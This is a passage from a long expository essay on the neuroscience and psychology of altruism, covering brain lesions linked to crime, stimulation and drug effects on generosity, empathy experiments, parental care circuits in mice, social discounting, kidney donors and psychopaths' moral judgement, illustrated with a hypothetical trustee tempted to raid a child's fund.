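In 1966, Charles Whitman killed 16 people in Texas. He left a note asking for an autopsy, which found a small tumour pressing on his amygdala. According to *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), most of the experts involved thought it impossible to establish whether the tumour had anything to do with the killings.

In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017) looked for a pattern across 17 published cases in which the timing of the injury and the crimes was clearer. Fifteen of the patients had no record of crime before their injury, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes. Nine of the injuries were in the middle or lower parts of the frontal lobes, but others were in the temporal lobes or elsewhere, and no single area was damaged in every case.

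Because damage can also disturb connected areas, Darby and colleagues asked whether the 17 injuries affected a common network. They traced each injury onto a standard brain, then used scans of healthy people at rest to find areas whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the injured spot. All 17 spots were linked in this way to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. Injuries that had caused four other neurological conditions did not show the same pattern. Darby and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in 23 more offenders, though the timing of their injuries was less certain.

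The network overlapped with areas that other studies had associated with valuing outcomes and understanding other minds, but not with those associated with empathy or self-control. Darby and colleagues did not test any of these abilities in the patients, so concluding that the offenders had trouble with the first two but not the others would be another reverse inference. The choice of method also affects the result. *The origins of evil*, a 2022 re-analysis of the same 17 injuries, used scans of people performing tasks instead of people at rest. The maps for the different injuries overlapped only weakly, and the resulting network was mainly associated with processing emotional faces.

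A 2025 follow-up compared 17 brain injuries that preceded crimes with 706 that had caused other symptoms (Neuroscience News, *Brain Injury Could Explain Sudden Criminal Behavior*). The best predictor of crime was damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the frontal and temporal lobes. Of the injuries that preceded crimes, 71% crossed this bundle, compared with 14% of the others (Dolan, 2025, *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract damage*). This could explain why injuries at either end of the bundle sometimes have similar effects. But the follow-up probably used the same 17 cases as Darby and colleagues, in which case it isn't an independent confirmation.

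Those percentages correspond to about 12 offenders and roughly 100 people with other symptoms who had damage to the bundle. We can't work out the risk of crime from these numbers, because the researchers gathered the offenders' cases separately. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said of the original 17 cases that doctors tend to write up a brain injury in an offender only when they think the injury and the crime are connected.

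*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) shows more clearly how people with similar injuries can differ. Of 47 people who had become aggressive after injuries connected to the vmPFC, 25 had reportedly committed crimes and 22 had not. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017), Darby's co-author Michael Fox said that nobody yet knew how well their method could predict crime, and the researchers noted that genes and circumstances probably also matter. The order of events in the 17 cases suggests that some injuries contributed to the crimes, but we could not predict from such an injury whether a particular trustee will steal.

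### Making people slightly more generous with an electric current

Jie Hu and colleagues first recorded people's electrical brain rhythms while they divided money with a partner. When people had less than their partner, those who gave more had more closely coordinated gamma rhythms (around 70 cycles per second) in a frontal area and a parietal area, towards the top and back of the head. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) tried to strengthen this coordination by sending weak alternating currents through both areas in step.

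The 44 students in the analysis repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing tokens with an anonymous partner, for real money. At different times they received gamma stimulation, slower alpha stimulation at 12 cycles per second, or a sham in which the current came on only briefly. When the generous option cost them money, they chose it with a probability of 0.16 under gamma, 0.15 under the sham and 0.14 under alpha. Each student made roughly 100 such choices in each condition, so gamma led to about one or two more generous choices per person.

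The model that best fitted these choices gives each option the value

(1 − ω) × (own tokens) + ω × (partner's tokens)

where ω is the weight on the partner's interests. Gamma stimulation raised the average ω to 0.15, from 0.13 under both alpha and the sham. At 0.13, a person is willing to give up one token only if the partner gains at least 6.7. At 0.15, a gain of 5.7 is enough. The students remained fairly selfish, but the price at which they would help had fallen by about 15%.

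A current could also make people look more generous by making their choices more random, as noise does in the drift-diffusion model. Hu and colleagues tested this by letting the consistency of choices in their model vary with the type of stimulation. They also tested whether the students had begun to care about the total number of tokens, whoever got them. Neither change improved the model enough to justify the added complexity, so the best explanation is still that the students gave more weight to their partner's interests.

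The effect itself is less secure. The differences in generous choices were significant only on one-tailed tests, which test for a change only in the predicted direction, and their 95% confidence intervals just included zero. The evidence for a change in ω was somewhat stronger (p = 0.013 for a difference among the three types of stimulation). The increase appeared mainly when the students had less than their partners, as the earlier recordings had suggested, but the difference between the two situations was not significant either. The current probably changed some choices, but Hu and colleagues didn't record brain activity during the stimulation, so they didn't show that it did so by coordinating the two areas.

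### Oxytocin and serotonin

Oxytocin is a hormone and chemical messenger with a role in attachment between parents and children and between mates. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports two experiments with the shock task. The first, with 80 people, is the one in which hyperaltruism vanished when the money would save participants from a loss. It vanished because an extra shock to the stranger no longer affected their choices more than an extra shock to themselves.

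In the preregistered second experiment, people took a nasal spray of oxytocin or salt water 35 minutes before the task. Oxytocin made no difference to hyperaltruism when people could gain money, but restored it when they were trying to avoid a loss. People who had taken oxytocin were also more likely to see the task as one of harming others, which seemed to explain part of the effect. The evidence for this explanation is statistical, because the researchers did not separately change how people saw the task.

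If the explanation is right, oxytocin might make a harm harder to ignore rather than simply add concern for others. The trustee who takes the money to avoid losing her house may think she is protecting her home, not robbing a child. Oxytocin might make it harder for her to ignore the robbery, but have little effect on a trustee who already sees it as robbery and doesn't mind.

Serotonin seems to have a broader effect. In an experiment Crockett and others published in 2015, citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the brain's available serotonin, raised κ for people's own pain as well as for a stranger's. So a drug can make someone less willing to hurt others without increasing their concern for others in particular. In the same experiment, levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, made people less hyperaltruistic.

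### The differences that were there before

The students whom Hu and colleagues stimulated differed from one another far more than the current changed them on average. The standard error of the average ω was 0.02, which for 44 people implies that individual weights typically lay about 0.13 from the average. The current moved the average by 0.02, less than a sixth of that. Stimulating both the loyal trustee and the calculating trustee would probably have left them almost as far apart as before.

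Better stimulation might produce larger shifts, but it would still not explain the gap. Hu and colleagues compared each student's results under different currents, and drug trials use a placebo for a similar purpose. These designs are good at identifying causes because they prevent existing differences between people from affecting the result. The lesion studies have to assume that patients were much like the comparison groups before their injuries. None of these methods can show why one healthy person starts with a weight near zero and another with a high one. Even if oxytocin made the calculating trustee leave the money alone, that would not show that a lack of oxytocin had caused him to steal.

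## Concern for others: what it takes to value a child's future

Electric currents and drugs can slightly change how much weight a person gives to a stranger's interests, but that doesn't tell us what giving them weight consists of. The usual answer is empathy, a word that covers several things. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* lists three: sharing someone's emotion, working out what she thinks and feels, and wanting her to be better off. The psychologist Daniel Batson calls the third empathic concern, which the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) defines as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need".

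A skilled torturer understands pain well. He knows which threats frighten a prisoner most and when she is about to give in, and he uses this knowledge to hurt her more. The calculating trustee might similarly foresee exactly how the child will feel on finding the fund empty, and use that insight to write a letter that heads off awkward questions.

An experienced nurse can clean a patient's burn without feeling any distress. She would probably do it worse if she winced along with him. But she wants him to recover, and she looks in on him again before going home. Someone who shared his pain might leave the room to relieve their own distress.

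So a person can understand suffering without feeling concern, and can feel concern without sharing the suffering. Understanding, sharing and concern probably support one another in most people, since it is hard to care about a need you haven't noticed. But measuring one of them is a poor way to measure another. In the shock experiments, for example, the strength of the brain's response to a stranger's pain did not predict who would give up money to prevent it.

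### Whether concern is really for the other person

If the nurse helps to avoid feeling guilty, her ultimate goal is her own comfort. Batson and Shaw (1991) note in *Evidence for Altruism* that psychologists had long assumed all helping was like this. Batson's rival hypothesis is that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare, and that any good feeling the helper gets afterwards is a side effect.

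In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women watched on a video screen as a student called Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks that clearly distressed her. Elaine was an actress and the shocks were fake. After two of the ten rounds, the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place. If they refused, observers who had agreed to watch only two rounds could leave, while the others would have to watch the remaining eight. To increase concern for Elaine, the researchers also told half the women that she shared their values and interests.

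| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 2 of 11 helped (18%) | 7 of 11 helped (64%) |
| Elaine seemed similar | 10 of 11 helped (91%) | 9 of 11 helped (82%) |

We would expect people who want only to stop feeling upset to leave when they easily can. Most of the women did leave when Elaine seemed different from them, but nearly all of them helped when she seemed similar, even though they could have left.

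An egoist can reply that a woman who expected to feel guilty about Elaine all evening could not have escaped that guilt by leaving the room. Batson spent years testing versions of this reply. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) list experiments against the idea that people who feel empathy help to relieve their own distress or to avoid disapproval, guilt or shame. To test the guilt explanation, for instance, researchers gave people a good excuse for not helping, and those who felt a lot of concern mostly helped anyway.

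Cialdini and colleagues were impressed by these results but proposed instead that people help those in whom they see part of themselves. In their own experiments, empathic concern no longer predicted helping once they controlled for how much people felt at one with the person in need. The Elaine experiment is especially open to this objection, because the researchers had created concern for Elaine by making her seem similar to the participants. Batson and colleagues replied the same year with experiments that found little sign of such merging between self and other. No experiment can rule out every possible selfish motive, but defenders of egoism have had to keep proposing subtler ones.

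Even if the egoist is right that the loyal trustee leaves the fund alone only because she would feel terrible about robbing a child, that does not explain why she would feel terrible and the other trustee would not.

Concern for one person can also lead someone to wrong another. In 1995, Batson and colleagues let people move a terminally ill girl up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Of those who had imagined how the girl felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective. Similarly, a trustee might raid the fund out of concern for a sick nephew.

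### Caring for the young

Two related hypotheses trace concern for strangers to the care of offspring. In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland argued that mammals evolved to treat their young almost as extensions of themselves, with the help of oxytocin and related chemicals, and that some species then extended this care to mates, relatives and friends. She argued that moral rules grew out of these attachments. The psychologist Stephanie Preston proposes, more specifically, that the brain systems that make a mother rat retrieve a pup that has strayed from the nest also move people to help strangers. According to *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* (Vickers, Seidler and colleagues, 2023), a study from Preston's group, this response is expected when the victim is helpless and distressed, and needs immediate help that the observer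 can give.

The evidence about parental care itself is excellent, at least in mice. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but males that have mated stop at about the time their own pups are due, and then look after them. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, traced much of this care to cells that make a chemical messenger called galanin. The cells lie in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps control basic drives.

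Wu and colleagues used a toxin to destroy these galanin cells in some males. Three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 males that had lost more than half of the cells cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 males that still had them. Destroying a similar number of a different type of cell in the same area had no such effect. In other males, the researchers made the galanin cells respond to light, then shone light on them through a fibre in the brain whenever the mouse touched a pup with its snout. Six virgin males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 with it, and many began grooming the pups instead.

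*Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes how later research has filled in much of the surrounding circuit. Cells in a neighbouring area promote attacks on pups, and each group of cells inhibits the other. Pregnancy hormones make the galanin cells respond more selectively to pups. Hunger can make virgin females neglect or attack pups by inhibiting cells in the medial preoptic area, but it does not make them attack if they have already spent time around pups.

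This is probably as close as neuroscience has come to a mechanistic explanation of caring behaviour. It specifies the parts involved and what they do, has held up when researchers intervened on those parts, and can explain why a male attacks a pup one month and grooms one the next. It is less useful for explaining why one mother is more attentive than another, although Jamieson and Kohl report that mice with more oestrogen receptors in the medial preoptic area tend to be better mothers.

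The evidence on human parents is correlational. Jamieson and Kohl report that pictures and sounds of infants activate reward areas in mothers' brains, often more strongly for their own infant than for an unfamiliar one, and that this activity correlates with measures of attachment. *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences* compared 89 first-time parents. In fathers raising a child without a mother, the amygdala responded to the infant about as strongly as it did in mothers who were the main carers. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had stronger connections between the amygdala and an area used to understand other people. Caring for a child may have changed these men's brains, but men whose brains already worked this way may also have chosen to do more childcare.

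### Extending care to other adults and strangers

If concern for strangers evolved from parental care, the two should share brain mechanisms. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a 2026 experiment in which mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. When the researchers silenced the cells in the medial preoptic area that had become active around pups, the mice comforted adults less. Both kinds of care also released dopamine in a reward area. Jamieson and Kohl describe the overlap between the cells involved in each kind of care as partial, and think it supports the hypothesis. It does, but it does not show which behaviour evolved first, because a general system for social contact could have served both from the start.

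Rats also change their behaviour to avoid harming each other. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues reported in 2020 that rats used their favourite food lever less once it also gave a neighbouring rat a shock, whether or not they knew the neighbour. They did so even if the lever delivered twice as much food as the alternative, but not if it delivered three times as much. Some rats avoided harm much more than others. When the researchers temporarily shut down the anterior cingulate cortex, an area that responds both to the rat's own pain and to others' pain, the rats became more willing to cause shocks. In a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, 23 of 30 rats learned to free a trapped companion, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions, such as an empty trap or one holding a toy rat.

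Batson's question about motives is even harder to answer for rodents. A rat might stop pressing the lever because squeals are unpleasant, or open a trap because it wants company. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note the suspicion that apparent helpers are calming themselves or preparing for a threat. Researchers also disagree about why mice lick and pull at the mouths of unconscious companions. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* reports that this wakes the companions, while *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* argues that oxytocin may simply make a mouse investigate a motionless animal, which leads it to lick.

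Animal research has nonetheless begun to explain how sharing distress could lead to care. Fadok (2026), in *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, points out that another animal's distress can make a mouse approach or withdraw. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, found that mice that came to share the stress of a cagemate in pain groomed it and licked its injuries. The hormone vasopressin excited cells in the amygdala that produced both the shared stress and, through a reward area, the grooming. Fadok cautions that it is unclear how specific the circuit is, whether it works the same way in both sexes, and whether people have anything like it.

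The mouse experiments therefore provide good evidence for a parental circuit and some evidence that part of it also helps mice to comfort other adults. It is still a conjecture that human concern for strangers depends on the same circuit. Caring for a stranger's child may be less different from caring for one's own than it sounds, because the virgin males that Wu and colleagues switched from attacking pups to grooming them had no pups of their own. Sheep are more selective, and a ewe learns her own lamb's smell in the first hours after birth. If humans inherited a broad response to helpless young, perhaps parents' preference for their own is what needs explaining. But *The evolution of the human healthcare system* calls care for strangers puzzling, since it is costly and the carer has no special family ties to the person who benefits. It allows that such care began as a by-product of care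 for relatives.

The hypothesis also fits some kinds of help better than others. Vickers and colleagues had 29 people in a scanner and 117 in a laboratory decide how much of their earnings to give to charities. The charities were described as helping either babies and children or adults, with help that was immediate or preparatory, and heroic or nurturing. For shipwrecked people, immediate heroic help meant jumping into the water, and preparatory nurturing help meant buying blankets in advance. People gave most to charities that offered young victims immediate, nurturing help. Those who showed this pattern more strongly also had more activity in brain areas that prepare movements, as Preston's model predicts.

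The loyal trustee's task has hardly any of these features. The child isn't crying, nobody needs rescuing, and the trustee helps by leaving an account alone for twelve years. A system that evolved to retrieve pups might explain why she would run to a child who had fallen into a pond, but it less obviously explains why she looks after the fund.

### How value falls with time and social distance

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. A simple formula describes their choices well:

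V = A / (1 + kD)

In the equation V = A / (1 + kD), V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose a theft would leave the child $10,000 poorer in twelve years. For someone with a k of 0.1 per year, that loss counts as $10,000 / 2.2, or about $4,500 today. With a k of 0.02, it counts as about $8,100.

Under this formula, people can change their minds merely because time passes. Say the trustee can spend $5,000 on the child now or leave it to grow into $10,000 in twelve years. With a k of 0.1, she values the later $10,000 at only about $4,500 today, so she spends the money now. Ten years earlier, the delays would have been 10 and 22 years, and she would have valued the two options at $2,500 and $3,125, so she would have planned to wait. A trustee could sincerely intend to preserve the fund and still spend it when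 the time came.

In 2006, the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin found that a formula of the same form describes generosity. They asked people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from 1 for the closest to 100 for perhaps a mere acquaintance, and measured how much money they would give up so that someone on the list could have $75. The value of that person's money fell with social distance:

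V = A / (1 + kN)

Here N is the person's place on the list, and k, which is separate from the k for delay, measures how steeply concern falls with distance. If the child is number 50 and the trustee's k is 0.05, a $10,000 loss to the child counts as $10,000 / 3.5, or about $2,900. The same loss to the person in second place would count as about $9,100.

The fraction 1/(1 + kN) can serve as the weight w in our earlier formula for theft, in which a trustee with a weight above 0.5 left the money alone. A trustee with a k of 0.05 has a weight of 0.29 and takes the money, while one with a k of 0.01 has a weight of 0.67 and leaves it. If we assume that the discounts for delay and distance multiply, the first trustee would value the child's $10,000 at about $1,300.

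How much people care about those close to them can vary independently of how fast their concern falls with social distance. *Social discounting of pain* describes an experiment in which testosterone made men less generous to distant people but not to close ones. In another experiment, stress made people more generous to those close to them but not to distant people. The calculating trustee might therefore still be devoted to his own children.

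Social discounting measures how generous people are with money they regard as their own, but the fund doesn't belong to the trustee. Someone who would give almost nothing to a distant acquaintance may still refuse to steal from her. The formula can describe how much the child's welfare matters to a trustee, but it doesn't include any rule against theft.

### Imagining someone's situation

Picturing a distant need may make people give it more weight. In three experiments that Brendan Gaesser and Daniel Schacter published in 2014, people read about someone in difficulty and then imagined a specific scene in which they helped, remembered a time when they had helped someone, or did a control task. Imagining and remembering both made people more willing to help. People were also more willing when the scene was more vivid, and neither stronger emotion nor a greater effort to see things from the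 other person's point of view seemed to explain this link.

Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues (2019), in *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality*, repeated the comparison in a scanner, with tasks that controlled for the effects of reading the story and of merely thinking about help. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), and in a set of areas that people use to remember and imagine scenes, predicted how much the tasks changed willingness to help. In a different laboratory, Ryan, Smitko and Campbell (2023), in *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation*, also found that younger and older adults were more willing to help after imagining it than after considering the style of the story. They were also more willing when the problem was familiar, such as online dating for the young or writing a cheque for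 the old.

These experiments measured what people said they would do, which can differ greatly from what they do when money is at stake. They also had people imagine themselves helping, which might work partly by making help seem easy. A trustee who pictures the child's first day at university is not imagining giving help, so the effect may not be the same.

Caring about the future also doesn't seem to require picturing it vividly. Carl Craver and other researchers have found that some people with amnesia cannot imagine their own future in any detail but still discount delayed money much as other people do. Similarly, a trustee may be able to act loyally knowing only that the child will be eighteen one day.

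### People who give a kidney to a stranger

According to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States gave a kidney to a stranger between 2001 and 2022. They had major surgery for someone they might never meet, so their donations are an unusually clear example of prosocial choice, which benefits someone else but burdens the chooser.

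In a 2014 study, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 such donors and 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. *Psychopathy to Altruism* notes that the size difference remained after the researchers allowed for total brain size, and that donors responded less to angry faces. The donors were also better at recognising fear. But recognising fear is a form of understanding, which a torturer also needs, and a stronger amygdala response does not by itself show concern. The groups were small, and the donors were scanned after their operations, so the study can't show that these differences existed before they donated.

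*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, a 2019 study, tested whether donors share other people's feelings. Donors and other participants waited for and received painful stimulation, and watched a stranger do the same. Compared with the other participants, donors had more similar patterns of activity in the anterior insula when dreading their own pain and when watching the stranger dread hers. The results for pain itself were less consistent. When the researchers prompted everyone to empathise, donors no longer differed from the others in their responses to the stranger's pain, so part of the difference may be that donors empathise more without prompting.

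In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, donors scored no higher than other people on a standard empathy questionnaire or on a measure of how they prefer to divide rewards. Some of the questionnaire's items involve comparing oneself with the average person, so donors may score normally because they think everyone feels as they do. The questionnaire also combines different kinds of empathy in one total, which could hide a difference in concern.

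The 2023 study *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* compared 347 people who had done something extraordinarily altruistic with 207 who had not. The altruists included kidney, liver and bone marrow donors, aid workers, and 27 people who had received a medal for risking their lives to save someone. They scored higher on honesty and humility, and they became less distressed when they saw others in trouble. The researchers also analysed 275 people's answers to a social discounting task and found that altruists' generosity fell less steeply with social distance than other people's did.

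The altruists' lower distress makes them resemble the nurse, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they help because they can't bear to watch suffering. The discounting result needs more careful interpretation, because saying that someone who gave a kidney to a stranger values strangers' welfare highly almost repeats the fact that she donated. But the task involved money, not organs, so the result does suggest that her concern extends beyond the donation.

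Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared the moral views of 61 kidney donors with those of 58 other people. Donors cared more about harm but no more about fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, and the two groups did not differ in their basic values, contrary to the researchers' predictions. Donors also more strongly supported the utilitarian idea that everyone's welfare counts equally, but they were no more supportive of harming one person to save several. Trolley problems alone might therefore have shown nothing unusual about the donors, which supports Kahane's complaint that approval of sacrifices in these dilemmas is a poor measure of impartial concern.

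## Whether psychopaths know right from wrong, and how they choose when money is at stake

Hervey Cleckley compared psychopathy to colour-blindness. A colour-blind driver can learn to stop when the top light is on without ever seeing red. Cleckley thought his patients similarly used moral words fluently without grasping what they meant. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, lists many philosophers and psychologists who have since accepted some version of this view. If it is right, the calculating trustee doesn't really know that it is wrong to rob a child. The rival view is that he knows this as well as anyone but doesn't care.

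We would expect people who lack moral understanding to give unusual answers about right and wrong even when they have nothing to gain, and people who understand but don't care to give ordinary answers and then behave badly. Researchers have mostly studied the answers, because they are much easier to collect than evidence of behaviour.

### Moral rules and mere conventions

In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking young children about misbehaviour that hurts somebody, such as hitting another child, and misbehaviour that only breaks a rule, such as wearing pyjamas to school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children treat the two differently by their fourth birthday. They say that hitting would be wrong even in another school or if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas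 is wrong only while there is a rule against it.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair put questions of this kind to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The psychopathic offenders, unlike the others, did not distinguish between moral rules and conventions. They treated conventions as moral rules, and tended to say that breaking them would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions. The psychopathic offenders were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

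Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes the usual explanation, which is that people who don't empathise with a victim fail to see her suffering as a reason against an act, whatever the rules are. They would then have only the rules to judge by, and little basis for telling one kind of rule from another. This could explain why Blair's psychopathic offenders didn't distinguish the two kinds of act, but not why they were too strict rather than too lenient.

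Sackris suggests that the men wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up, and points out that only six of the ten failed to draw the distinction the way the comparison group did. The suggestion about motive is plausible, but the men talked about victims' suffering less than other people did, and someone who wanted to sound reformed would presumably talk about it more.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 offenders a list of acts and told them how many of the acts other people had judged wrong regardless of the rules. This made it harder for offenders to look good by calling every act wrong, since some of those answers would be incorrect. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders performed, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. A sample of this size would probably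 have detected a correlation of 0.3 between psychopathy and performance, but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

The studies probably disagree partly because Blair's was so small and partly because the new format no longer rewarded strictness. The format also changed what the test measured, since Blair asked the men what they thought, while Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked them to sort the acts as other people would. A man could do this well and still privately regard the ban on assault as just another rule. So the second study is good evidence that psychopathic offenders know which acts society condemns most deeply, but weaker evidence that they themselves understand why.

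Blair reported similar results in 1997 for children with psychopathic tendencies, so Sackris slightly overstates the case when he says that every later attempt to replicate Blair's result failed. There is a more basic doubt about the test itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional misbehaviour for how serious children thought they were. Ordinary children then stopped distinguishing the two, and tended to find the conventional rules more binding. If the usual results depend on hitting seeming worse than wearing pyjamas, a person who fails the test may just have a different sense of what is serious.

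Some philosophers have nonetheless drawn practical conclusions from Blair's result. Levy argued in 2007 that psychopaths who can't tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention, such as a parking offence, deserve less blame for their crimes, or perhaps none. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols replied that we blame and punish people for breaking conventions too. A trustee who saw theft only as breaking the rules would still know he was breaking them.

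### Judgements about dilemmas, accidents and fear

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies of 4,376 people who had either answered sacrificial dilemmas such as the footbridge or taken tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. One question in these tests is whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. People are scored on their reasons rather than their verdict. Fear of punishment counts as an immature reason, and a principle such as the value of human life as a mature one.

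Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. If all these measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for psychopathy has about a 55% chance of also being in the top half for utilitarian answers and a 53% chance for unusual moral reasoning, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Individual studies of moral reasoning differed even in the direction of the correlation, and one from 1977 found that psychopaths reasoned more maturely than other people.

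These differences are much smaller than we would expect if psychopaths could not tell right from wrong. They may not reflect misunderstanding at all, since a convinced utilitarian would also give unusual answers to the dilemmas. Marshall and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment in which psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people judged sacrificial dilemmas in much the same way. The experimenters concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on that knowledge.

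When psychopathic people do approve of more sacrifices, they could be more concerned about the outcome or less concerned about doing harm. Gawronski and Ng think the second is far more likely, and studies with their CNI model support this view. The most consistent finding is that people with more psychopathic traits have a lower N, which measures sensitivity to moral norms. They are more like group B in the earlier example, whose answers barely changed whether a norm forbade an act or required it, than like someone who cares unusually much about the five people on the track.

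The wording of the question makes it harder to tell whether a low N reflects ignorance or indifference. Gawronski and Ng's sample dilemma ends with the question "Would you give the student the medication", and a person might answer yes and still think that doing so is wrong.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues gave 102 French students a set of moral dilemmas and a questionnaire on psychopathic traits. In one dilemma, poisonous fumes are about to reach 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. For each dilemma, the students said whether the action was acceptable and whether they would take it.

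Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice (p = 0.048), but no more likely to call it acceptable (p = 0.945). The link with choice came from the callous and manipulative traits, not the impulsive ones. Students who scored ten points higher on the part of the questionnaire that measures those callous and manipulative traits had about 1.5 times the odds of choosing the sacrifice.

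This is what we would expect if psychopathic traits affect what people are willing to do more than what they believe. But Tassy and colleagues analysed the two questions separately, and a significant result for only one doesn't establish that the effects differ. Judging by their estimates, the difference could be due to chance. The 102 students, 91 of them women, were also a long way from psychopathy, with an average score of 49 on a scale from 26 to 104. They also made no real choices, and people can be wrong about what they would do.

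*Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) cites another study with the same pattern and tests a further possibility with 60 male offenders in Germany. Psychopathic people can usually work out what someone else thinks or feels when a task requires it, but they seem less likely to do so unprompted. If so, a psychopathic trustee could describe the child's disappointment accurately if asked, but might not think of it while moving the money.

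Half of the men scored 25 or more on the PCL-R. The men answered one set of dilemmas in the ordinary way. In a second set, they saw distressed faces after each harmful choice but only had to guess whether the victim was a man or a woman. In a third, they had to say what emotion they had probably caused. The four groups of PCL-R traits (interpersonal, affective, lifestyle and antisocial) predicted different changes in the men's answers, some of them in opposite directions. This may be one reason total scores predict moral judgement so poorly. However, the pattern is complicated for a sample of 60 people, and because the faces appeared after each choice, they could influence only later choices.

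Some differences in judgement may be too narrow for standard dilemmas to detect. *Psychopaths and blame* and much of the other literature treat harm as a single category, but *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated frightening people from injuring them. In members of the public, psychopathic traits mainly affected judgements about causing fear. Someone with these traits might therefore know that assault is wrong but see little wrong with a threat.

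Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) also found that 20 psychopathic offenders judged accidental harms more permissible than 25 other offenders did. People who hear that a woman has poisoned a friend by mistake usually have to weigh her innocent intention against the friend's death. If the death prompts little feeling in them, they judge her by her intention. Patients with vmPFC damage err in the opposite direction, which is one reason not to think of psychopathy as just a milder version of that injury.

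The evidence as a whole counts against the view that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. Most seem to know what others consider wrong, and they usually make similar judgements. The exceptions tend to involve someone else's fear or suffering, so not knowing and not caring may not be entirely separate. A person who has never minded frightening anyone may also understand less well why it is wrong.

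### Whether psychopaths pursue their own gain

If psychopaths know the rules but don't care about other people, we might expect them to look after their own interests as carefully as the calculating trustee does.

Some experiments are consistent with this view. In 2008, Andreas Mokros and colleagues had psychopathic offenders play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The offenders cooperated less than healthy people and earned more. In 2010, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety gave away less than other prisoners in the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money.

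But in the ultimatum game, the same prisoners rejected more unfair offers than other prisoners did, although this left them with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so these men were giving up money to punish the other player. In the shock task, people with stronger psychopathic traits were less averse to their own pain as well as to a stranger's. Neither result looks like normal concern for oneself combined with a lack of concern for others.

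Cheating ought to be a strength of anyone who lives by exploiting people. Ermer and Kiehl (2010), in *Psychopaths are impaired in social exchange and precautionary reasoning*, tested whether psychopathic prisoners could recognise it, using a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Suppose the rule is "If a trustee takes money from the fund, she must spend it on the child." Four cards each describe one trustee, with what she took on one side and what she spent it on on the other. The sides you can see read:

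- took money
- took nothing
- spent money on the child
- spent money on herself

You need to turn over only the first and last cards, because only they could reveal a violation. A trustee who took nothing can't have broken the rule, and neither can one who spent the money on the child.

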